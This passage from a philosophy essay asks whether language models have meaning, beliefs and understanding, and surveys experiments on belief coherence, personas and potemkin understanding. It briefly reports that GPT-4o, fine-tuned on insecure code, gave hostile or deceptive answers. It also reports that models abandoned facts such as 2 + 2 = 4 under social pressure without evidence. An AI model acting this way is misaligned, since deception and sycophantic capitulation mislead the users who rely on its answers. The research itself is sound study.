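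Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue on several grounds that models lack even implicit intentions. Programs break text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, so a token need not be a unit of meaning. They also say that the network encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant. And because the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, they doubt that it can encode the fact that its data is language. They conclude that the outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. Readers could do the same with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence.

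The claim about "bat" is true only of the network's initial embedding. Self-attention then updates it, so after a few layers the embedding can depend on whether the earlier words were about caves or cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the training data had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on this language would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. So the weights alone cannot determine what the words mean.

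But brains may not determine what people mean on their own either. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different liquid fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. Someone there could be in the same brain state as a person on Earth but mean that other liquid by "water". If surroundings and history help determine what people mean, they could also determine what a model's words mean.

Lederman and Mahowald think that most of a model's text could be meaningful even if the model has no intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a photocopier and the machine copies it, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. A language model writes new sentences, but it takes its words from meaningful text, and it produces intelligible text because its training data was intelligible. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. A program that picked words at random might produce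 "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because it would be intelligible only by chance.

The reference of a new name is harder to explain as something copied from the training data. When asked to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. If nobody in the training data called him by that name, the model cannot have copied the name's reference.

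Inner states may get their meaning from human intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that model outputs can refer because of what the designers intended. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer, though no employee was thinking of him. A thermostat can display a true temperature without having intentions of its own. The article bases its account of how the model works partly on ChatGPT's own explanations. These are weaker evidence than a study of the network, but the point about the bank doesn't depend on them.

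Lederman and Mahowald object that a model's ability to refer doesn't seem to depend on its designers' intentions. One team might build a chatbot while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to Robespierre. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, since a random process might have generated the prompt. An account that relies on readers would count too many things as meaningful. If a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

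Lederman and Mahowald take the new names a model produces as some evidence that it has intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that "Marion Starlight" has only ersatz meaning, like the model's other words. But their own account of implicit intention makes this reply hard to defend if the model has thoughts. On that account, if a state about Robespierre explains why the model wrote what it did, the model implicitly intended to write about him. The dispute over what the model's outputs mean therefore depends largely on whether its inner states are about anything.

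### Content from consciousness

None of the theories applied to the frog involves experience, and some philosophers think this is why the theories cannot settle what its cells mean. According to theories of phenomenal intentionality, original content comes from consciousness.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that what an experience is like gives it content. When somebody sees a red ball on a table, the experience itself presents the world as being a certain way, and the world may or may not be that way. They argue that a brain in a vat with exactly the same experiences would share this content, although it had never encountered a ball. They also think that there is something it is like to have a thought, and that this helps give the thought its content.

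The best argument for the view is that physical facts alone seem to leave content indeterminate. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", since the two always occur together. Facts about causes, information and natural selection don't obviously settle which meaning is right, because whatever carries information about rabbits also carries information about their parts.

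Kripke gave a mathematical example. He defined an operation called "quus", written ⊕ here:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. All their answers fit both addition and quus, a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Those answers don't settle which one they meant. On a dispositional account, they meant addition because they would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57. But what people would answer doesn't settle what they meant either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime.

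Yet most of us are sure that we think about rabbits and addition, not rabbit parts and quus. If our thoughts have definite contents that the physical facts don't determine, something else must determine them, and consciousness is an obvious candidate. Horgan and Tienson argue that thinking about rabbits is a different experience from thinking about rabbit parts.

One can resist this argument by accepting some indeterminacy, as Quine and Dennett do. Lewis instead argued that some properties are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what we mean. On his view, addition is a better candidate than quus, even though both fit the evidence. It is also hard to see how an experience could rule out quus, since somebody who has never thought about numbers above 56 presumably has no feeling that covers them. So the argument is more convincing for perception than for abstract thought.

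Searle reached a similar view through a different argument. He pointed out that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, because a desire can represent the liquid as water and not as H₂O. He thought that facts about neurons and behaviour could never fully capture this difference, but that it is intrinsic to a conscious desire. He therefore held that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious, a claim he called the connection principle.

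Unconscious belief is the hardest problem for all these views. Even when Harry is asleep, he believes that plaid ties are hideous. Searle would say that Harry's brain is in a state that can produce the conscious thought. But reading an old diary can also prompt that thought, and the diary has no beliefs about ties. Searle needs to explain why the brain state already has the thought's content and the diary doesn't.

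Searle's principle also conflicts with much of cognitive science. Psychologists often say that states in early vision represent edges, although people can never become conscious of those states. Searle accepts that such states have no content and are just neurons firing. On this view, scientists can still describe how the neurons work, but they cannot say that a cell misrepresented an edge.

On Adam Pautz's more flexible account, sensory experience has content of its own, and beliefs get theirs from the best interpretation of the whole person, given those experiences and what the person is disposed to do. Interpreters therefore don't have to start from behaviour alone. Harry can keep his belief while he sleeps because the best interpretation of his experiences and dispositions includes it. This explains unconscious belief better than Searle does, but it relies heavily on interpretation. A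 functionalist will ask why the interpretation must start from experiences rather than from information that a system takes in without feeling anything. Pautz has to answer that unfelt information doesn't have definite enough content to start from, so his view again depends on the argument from indeterminacy.

If content comes from consciousness, a nurse's assistant program that feels nothing has no beliefs about drawers, however well its activations track them. Probes would find useful information in the network, but not thoughts. The program could still have quasi-beliefs and beliefs*, since neither requires consciousness, and its sentences could get their meaning from people.

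These views allow for machine thought, because a conscious machine could have states with content. But on Pautz's account, what the machine experienced would also matter. If all it ever felt was a faint hum, its experiences would give an interpreter little reason to credit it with beliefs about pills. Likewise, if frogs have no experiences, the firing of their cells never meant "fly" or anything else, and the frog that snapped at the pellet was not mistaken about it.

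## Whether language models behave as believers do

Dispositionalists and interpretationists can ask whether a language model has beliefs without first settling what its activations mean, because they look at what it is disposed to say and do. A believer's answers, bets and decisions should be consistent with one another. Suppose the nurse's assistant program says there is a 60 per cent chance that the pills are in the second drawer. If it has that degree of belief, it should also send the nurse to that drawer before any less likely one, and it should accept a bet that wins two points if the pills are there and loses one point if they aren't. If the program turns the bet down, the number it gave may be unrelated to whatever guides its choices.

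What a model does depends on what it wants as well as what it believes, as with Anna and her umbrella. A model that refuses the bet may be averse to gambling. Experimenters can deal with this by telling the model what is at stake, or by looking for patterns that would hold whatever it wanted.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They took the interpretationist criterion as their starting point and asked whether an observer who attributes a degree of belief to a model can predict what it will do next. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

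- **Medicine:** does a patient with a certain age, weight and medical history have chronic kidney disease?
- **A game of hidden roles:** in a game of Werewolf, seen from one player's point of view, is a particular other player secretly a werewolf?
- **Social science:** in a survey experiment, will the average result be higher in condition A than in condition B?

Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard to the model, and the remaining 12 set the stakes in one of three ways. If *p* is the chance that the patient has the disease, the following three prompts call for the same choice:

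- **A threshold:** screen the patient if *p* is at least 33.3 per cent.
- **A bet at 2 to 1:** win two points if the patient has the disease and lose one otherwise. The average gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, which is positive if *p* is more than 1/3.
- **A doubled cost of misses:** missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. On average, not screening costs 2*p* and screening costs 1 − *p*, so screening is cheaper if *p* is more than 1/3.

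Someone who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three if they put the chance at 40 per cent, and no to all three if they put it at 25 per cent. Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This number stands for the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the formula that links it to the model's choice is

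logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope β*ⱼ* measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, so that value of *z* is its threshold. The probabilities that the model states vary around *z* itself, which ties the hidden number to the ordinary scale.

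For example, suppose a model's threshold for the 2-to-1 bet is one third and its slope is 4. It will accept the bet 94 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5, and 6 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2. With a slope of 1, the figures are 67 and 33 per cent. The second model still makes the right choice more often than not, but its degree of belief is a poor guide to what it will do.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the slopes and thresholds from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order when the model responded to them differently. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction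 1. Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and their choices followed *z* only weakly and with a lot of noise.

One hidden number for each case also seems to be enough, since neither adding a second nor using a more flexible formula noticeably improved the predictions. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder left out one domain and one way of setting the stakes while fitting the formula, then tested it on those. This makes it less likely that the formula had only picked up quirks of particular prompts.

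In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Asking such a model for a probability is therefore a good way to find out what it believes, at least in the sense of belief that the experiment measures. GPT-5.6 Terra also switched from no to yes close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models switched further from the thresholds, and often needed a higher probability to say yes when the prompt described the choice as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief, but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. People who are "fairly sure" of something can also have trouble turning that into odds.

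These results are the best evidence so far that capable models meet the interpretationist's standard, but they cover a narrow kind of behaviour. Each case involved one yes-or-no question, and the model made each decision in isolation. The prompt also supplied the patient's details or the transcript of the game, so the experiment measured judgments that the model formed on the spot, not standing beliefs like Harry's about plaid ties. Coherence can also require little knowledge. A program that treated older patients as more likely to be ill could give 16 matching answers about every patient with no other information about kidneys.

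An experiment on outputs also cannot show how a model produces them. Block's lookup-table machine could pass such an experiment if its programmers had written consistent replies. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. Representationalists would want to find *z* inside the network, and Schwitzgebel would want to know whether the model feels anything.

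### When stated beliefs and choices come apart

Other experimenters have treated a model's stated probability as its belief and checked whether its choices fit. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used two tests that don't depend on the model's preferences. The first is whether the stated probability reflects all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives each of several patients a 20 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them, and those it diagnoses usually turn out to have it. Its decisions then carry information that is missing from its stated probabilities.

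Yamin and colleagues tried this on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but Llama failed by the most. Knowing a model's decision in addition to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and about 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

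The second test is whether the model's choices move steadily in one direction as its stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and only one clearly failed. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves just like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated beliefs. Passing both would still not rule out a clever liar whose stated probabilities and choices both fit a belief it doesn't hold.

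Bryan Wilder worked on both studies, and their results are compatible. If a stated probability is a slightly inaccurate measurement of a degree of belief, it will leave out some information, and an observer who combines 16 answers will get a better measurement. The predictions from *z* could have failed, and for small models they largely did, so a defender of machine belief cannot use this explanation to dismiss every mismatch as noise.

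Older models did much worse when they had to bet. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the models the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 30 per cent chance should bet against it if the market's odds are 50 per cent. No model bet in line with its stated belief more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

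A model might reasonably treat the market's odds as evidence and move its own estimate towards them. That would explain bets that were too small, but not bets on the wrong side, because an estimate that moves from 30 to 40 per cent is still below 50. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal of the bets, the models mostly chose the same side. Their bets were more consistent with one another than with the probabilities they had stated. An interpretationist could conclude that the bets reveal a belief and that the stated probability was a poor report of it.

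The same models did better at defending their answers. Pal and colleagues told them that an answer was wrong and recorded whether they kept it. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that a model always keeps confident answers at least as often as doubtful ones, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. So confidence affected whether the models kept their answers, though unevenly.

### Beliefs that break the laws of probability

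Degrees of belief should also be consistent with one another. If someone gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 60 per cent chance, a bookmaker can sell them two bets at 60p each, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it doesn't. The buyer pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning from models that forecast stock returns. They found substantial incoherence in the forecasts, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold.

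*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a similar rule, the law of total probability. For example, a patient's chance of recovery must equal the chance of recovery if infected times the chance of infection, plus the chance of recovery if not infected times the chance of no infection. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Longer reasoning was not related to whether incoherence persisted. Incoherence clustered on particular questions, where a model was also more likely to be wrong.

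Believers also have to change their minds by the right amount, which Bayes' theorem gives. If a patient has a 20 per cent chance of diabetes, the odds are 1 to 4. A test result three times as likely in people with diabetes as in people without it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked for a probability, and then revealed the rest. They compared the new probability with the one that the models' earlier answers implied. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points in the most consistent model and about 50 in the least. In every model except GPT-4o, the estimate made with more evidence predicted the diagnosis worse than the first one had.

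Later work gives a more mixed picture. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' starting probabilities are inaccurate, so exact calculation with them gives poor answers.

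Breaking the laws of probability does not rule out having beliefs, since people break them too. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that the deviations in earlier models resembled human ones. A model's probability estimates may also be incoherent either because its beliefs are or because the method of asking distorts them, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose choices fitted their stated beliefs well did not necessarily obey the laws of probability well. An interpretationist needs the fit between beliefs and choices more than obedience to those laws, because that fit makes a belief useful in predicting behaviour.

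Davidson's interpreter assumes a good deal of rationality, so his view can accommodate only limited incoherence. If an irrelevant sentence in the prompt changes a model's forecast, an observer who knows the model's earlier answer can no longer predict its next one. The evidence suggests that capable models are coherent when the prompt states the whole case and the question is simple, but less so when their answers to many related questions have to be consistent.

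### Giving way under pressure

The conditions for belief* require a model's dispositions to be fairly stable unless new evidence arrives. In trials in March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that models' answers to some questions were unstable. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, listed the atomic numbers of manganese, iron and cobalt, and then said in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes refused to choose. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models had no beliefs* on such matters, but he found their answers very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

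Models held common knowledge less securely when a user pressed them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for commitments so central that a believer protects them even without an answer to every objection. They tried to talk models out of five claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that the Earth is not flat, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They offered no evidence against them. In some conversations, they got the model to agree that it and the user were friends, then said that friends must trust each other. In others, they got it to admit that its convictions were only statistical products of its training, then asked how it could be sure of anything.

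The study covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models dropped or suspended each of these commitments. Some of the newer models held out longer and rejected arguments that had worked on the older ones. The supplement to an earlier version listed Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as having resisted on all five subjects, but the later version reports that at least one line of argument succeeded against each commitment.

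A model that gives way like this without being given evidence fails one of the conditions for belief*, but it may keep many of the other dispositions. If it agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 but still added up a shopping bill correctly, it would look less like someone who had changed their mind than like someone humouring a friend. Some of the concessions were also partial. In one conversation, GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landings were fake but did not assert that they were. Sokol and colleagues claim only that these five commitments did not behave like core beliefs in their conversations, not that models have no core beliefs.

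### Which entity has the beliefs?

If two nurses disagree about where the pills are, neither is necessarily incoherent. Likewise, conflicting answers from two conversations with one language model show incoherence only if a single believer is responsible for both. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence while the model plays one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether forecasts made in different roles should agree. How much incoherence there is therefore depends partly on whether the believer is taken to be the model, the model in one conversation, or the model in one role.

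*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates that Chalmers considers. The first is the model, the abstract function that its weights define. Chalmers rejects it because an abstract function does not change during a conversation, and because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The weights are also unlikely to contain information about one ward's drawers.

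A particular computer running the model does not fit much better. A service may process the first message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and each machine handles many other conversations at the same time. Chalmers therefore turns to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. But some services switch between models during a conversation, so a single conversation can involve several virtual instances. He settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. He compares the result with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home.

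Jonathan Birch objects that nothing psychological connects the parts of a thread. He thinks the network passes only the transcript from one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that it passes on much more, because self-attention draws on stored results from the processing of every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some links of this kind carry plans, such as the rhyming word Claude picks before it writes a line, which in one case was "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it".

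Beckmann and Butlin use the same example against threads. If a service switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would read the transcript but not inherit the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. They conclude that a conversation between a user and two models contains two minds in succession. But if the same model moves to another machine, it rebuilds practically the same inner states from the transcript.

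Its proponents acknowledge that this argument depends on representationalism. Suppose the nurse's assistant switches models after reading the ward's records. Both models will name the second drawer, act on that answer and correct themselves if the drawer is empty. A dispositionalist can say that the thread has believed the same thing throughout, even though every activation has been replaced.

The believer could also be a persona, a stable character with its own values and apparent beliefs. Developers train chatbots to take on the persona of a helpful assistant, but a network can produce others. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of test questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code never did. Later work traced this change to directions in the network's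 activations that can be adjusted to strengthen or weaken character traits.

Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways to identify minds with personas. On one, a mind is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a new mind appears when the persona changes. On the other, all the conversations in which the same model adopts the same persona belong to one mind. To test how a persona persists, they took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited the stored activations from its earlier replies without changing the transcript. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a "language model" all ten times. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that the persona persists partly through the network's inner states and not only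 through the text.

The idea of personas helps address Congdon's point that telling a model to play a villain can reverse its apparent beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that ordinary role-play leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact, while fine-tuning alters them more broadly. An assistant that plays a villain and names the wrong drawer for the pills may therefore still represent them as being in the second drawer. In that case the assistant would be acting a part, and the villain would not be a new believer.

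However, it seems more plausible to attribute values to a persona than beliefs about a drawer. Thousands of conversations can share the helpful assistant's character while only one contains the ward's records. If they all belong to one mind, that mind can answer a question about the pills in one conversation but not in the others. Identifying minds with personas inside a single conversation avoids this problem, but implies that a believer can cease to exist halfway through, when the persona changes. Those who identify the mind with the virtual instance would say that the same believer has changed character, as the railway worker Phineas Gage did in the nineteenth century after an iron rod passed through his brain.

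Smolin and Wilder measured part of this disagreement. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, start reasoning about each case five times. From each beginning, they collected five independent estimates of the probability. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on the reasoning that came before them. If the reasoning made no difference, estimates that shared a beginning would be no closer to one another than to the rest.

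An observer could also predict a model's decisions better from its estimates when both followed the same reasoning, though estimates that followed different reasoning usually still helped. So the weights give a model similar opinions at the start of every conversation, and these then diverge somewhat as the model reasons in each one. Two nurses who ask the same model the same hard question may get different answers, and each answer may be a good guide to what the model will do next in that nurse's conversation.

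## Whether language models understand

A system can give consistent answers about kidney disease while knowing almost nothing else about kidneys. A model could therefore have beliefs by the interpretationist's standard and still understand very little. People who disagree about whether models understand often mean different things by "understand".

Understanding a sentence means knowing what it says. A visitor can understand "The pills are in the second drawer" without knowing any pharmacology. Understanding a subject also requires seeing how the facts about it fit together. A pharmacist who understands warfarin, for example, can explain why a patient taking it should be wary of aspirin. The feeling of understanding, such as the sudden sense that a proof is obvious, is an unreliable sign of either kind of understanding. A student can have this feeling while following a proof and then be unable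 to do the exercise below it.

Searle's Chinese room and Bender and Koller's octopus are about understanding sentences, while researchers who test models usually ask about their grasp of a concept or subject. The feeling of understanding matters most to philosophers who think, as Searle came to, that only a conscious being can understand anything. Asking a model about this feeling doesn't help. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) finds little argument or evidence for taking a model's claims about its own consciousness seriously, although it also judges that models are surely more than "stochastic parrots".

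### Understanding as an ability

On Ryle's account, understanding is part of knowing how, so people who understand a subject can explain it, apply it to new cases, extend it and correct mistakes. A pharmacist who understands the danger of aspirin, for example, can explain it, spot it in a new prescription, work out what to expect from a similar drug and notice an error in a leaflet.

Many philosophers of knowledge describe understanding as a grasp of connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace the idea from Wittgenstein to recent work by Jonathan Kvanvig and Stephen Grimm. This idea fits the ability view well, because someone who sees how things are connected can handle unfamiliar situations and say what would have happened if something had been different.

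The usual objection is that a system may succeed without understanding. A student who has bought the exam paper will do well in the exam, and Block's lookup-table machine would do well in any conversation. Critics tend to suspect that language models do something similar with statistics. A program that has counted how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" can finish the sentence without any idea of what a pet is. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), some people attribute models' successes to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching, and the dispute stems from deeper disagreements about language and cognition.

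Defenders of the ability view can accept much of this objection. The student with the stolen paper fails as soon as the questions change, so the student never had the ability the exam was meant to test. But defenders still have to say how wide a range of new questions a system must answer to count as understanding, and a critic may still think it matters how the system produces its answers.

### The whole hog argument

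In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think philosophers have made the question harder than it is. They argue from two premises that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans.

The observation premise is that language models understand our questions and answer them. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the capital is Paris. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you reply that Gareth Evans did, it accepts the correction.

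The network premise is that mental capacities come together:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering a question is an action. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
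- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Together, the premises imply that language models know, believe, intend and reason. Cappelen and Dever conclude that models can also have desires, make plans and carry them out. They leave out consciousness, which they think is too hard to deal with in the same book.

They insist that they are not functionalists, because they treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. In the same way, they argue, the Chinese room and the nation of China show at most that good answers could mislead us. On their view, a critic has to identify something that minds need and show that language models lack it.

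The network premise is the easier one to defend. Someone might grant that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but deny that Claude knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we find out what other people know from their answers, and that school exams would be pointless if correct answers were not evidence of knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever defend the observation premise by arguing that people are very good at telling what has a mind. They put our reliability well above 99 per cent. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a colleague for an object, and the few people who were taken in by the chatbot ELIZA soon noticed their mistake. Many people have talked to language models at length and judged that the models understood them, so the two conclude that we should believe this unless we find evidence against it.

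This record is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes mostly from easy cases. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a human being, so people had little practice telling minds apart from fluent machines that lack them. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we detect people rather than minds, and answer that readers of fiction readily attribute minds to creatures with very strange bodies. But a novelist decides which characters have minds, so reading novels doesn't test whether we can detect them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots produce meaningful language, but agrees with earlier critics that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions.

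The comparison with Jones has a similar weakness. If we learned that Jones was an actor on a film set, the knife would no longer be good evidence of murder. Developers train language models to write like people, so we have reason to expect humanlike answers whether or not the models understand anything. Fluency alone is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a stranger on a train, and we need more demanding tests.

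### Shanahan on words like "knows"

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they attack the claim that a language model is *just* autocomplete. They compare it to saying that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. The bill is made of those materials, but that doesn't mean it has no value.

A well-known sentence in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), an early cautionary paper by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, seems to contain this mistake. Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" model does not really know anything because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts sequences.

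Shanahan has since rejected this reading and said that he should have chosen his words more carefully. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was not making a claim about what models ultimately are. Following Wittgenstein, he was asking when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief" without caveats, and his answer depends on the system:

1. A bare-bones model only returns probabilities for the next token. It does nothing by itself, so talk of its beliefs is misleading.
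2. A chatbot at least behaves in some way. It is natural to say that it "thinks" you wrote a certain paper, but only loosely.
3. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages or run code are closer to the creatures for which people first needed the word.
4. Systems that control a robot or a character in a virtual world are closer still.

Shanahan gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot can't look. Shanahan thinks words like "belief" were originally used in situations like the person's.

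By this standard, the caution appropriate to the chatbots of 2022 fits current agents less well. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light each key and read the knob, and wrote six games. It had to find something out and act on it, much like a person who goes to look in the pot.

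### Defining a concept and misusing it

A more demanding test is whether a model can use the concepts it explains. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. People misunderstand most concepts in only a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

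To state this precisely, let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation *f* gives each text in *X* the value 1 if it counts the text as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that only a person with the correct interpretation could get entirely right:

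if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A language model's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ, in which case the model could answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

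They used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They did much worse when they had to use the concepts they had defined:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
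|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28 per cent (guessing would give 50) |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a certain player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40 per cent |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 40 per cent |

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later to judge whether that example was correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but the small reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent. Some models therefore seem to have had conflicting versions of a concept rather than a single mistaken one.

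The study's weak point is its assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it. Ryle's soldier accepts everything in Clausewitz but is still a poor general, and a student can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to notice it in a story. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a competent person would not make, but these are weaker evidence than a human error rate on the same tasks. Their other check is more persuasive. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with a concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. Some failures with rhymes and syllables may have a narrower cause, since models receive tokens rather than sounds.

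The results are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models did not show that it understood the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models understood nothing, because the models usually classified examples correctly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates should not be applied to current models. One Useful Thing reports that the gaps in Fable 5.2's abilities are no longer about simple errors. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that current models may fail in different ways.

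### Levels of understanding inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in how a network produces its answers. They think a single model uses many mechanisms, some that merely copy or count and more sophisticated ones that support three levels of understanding.

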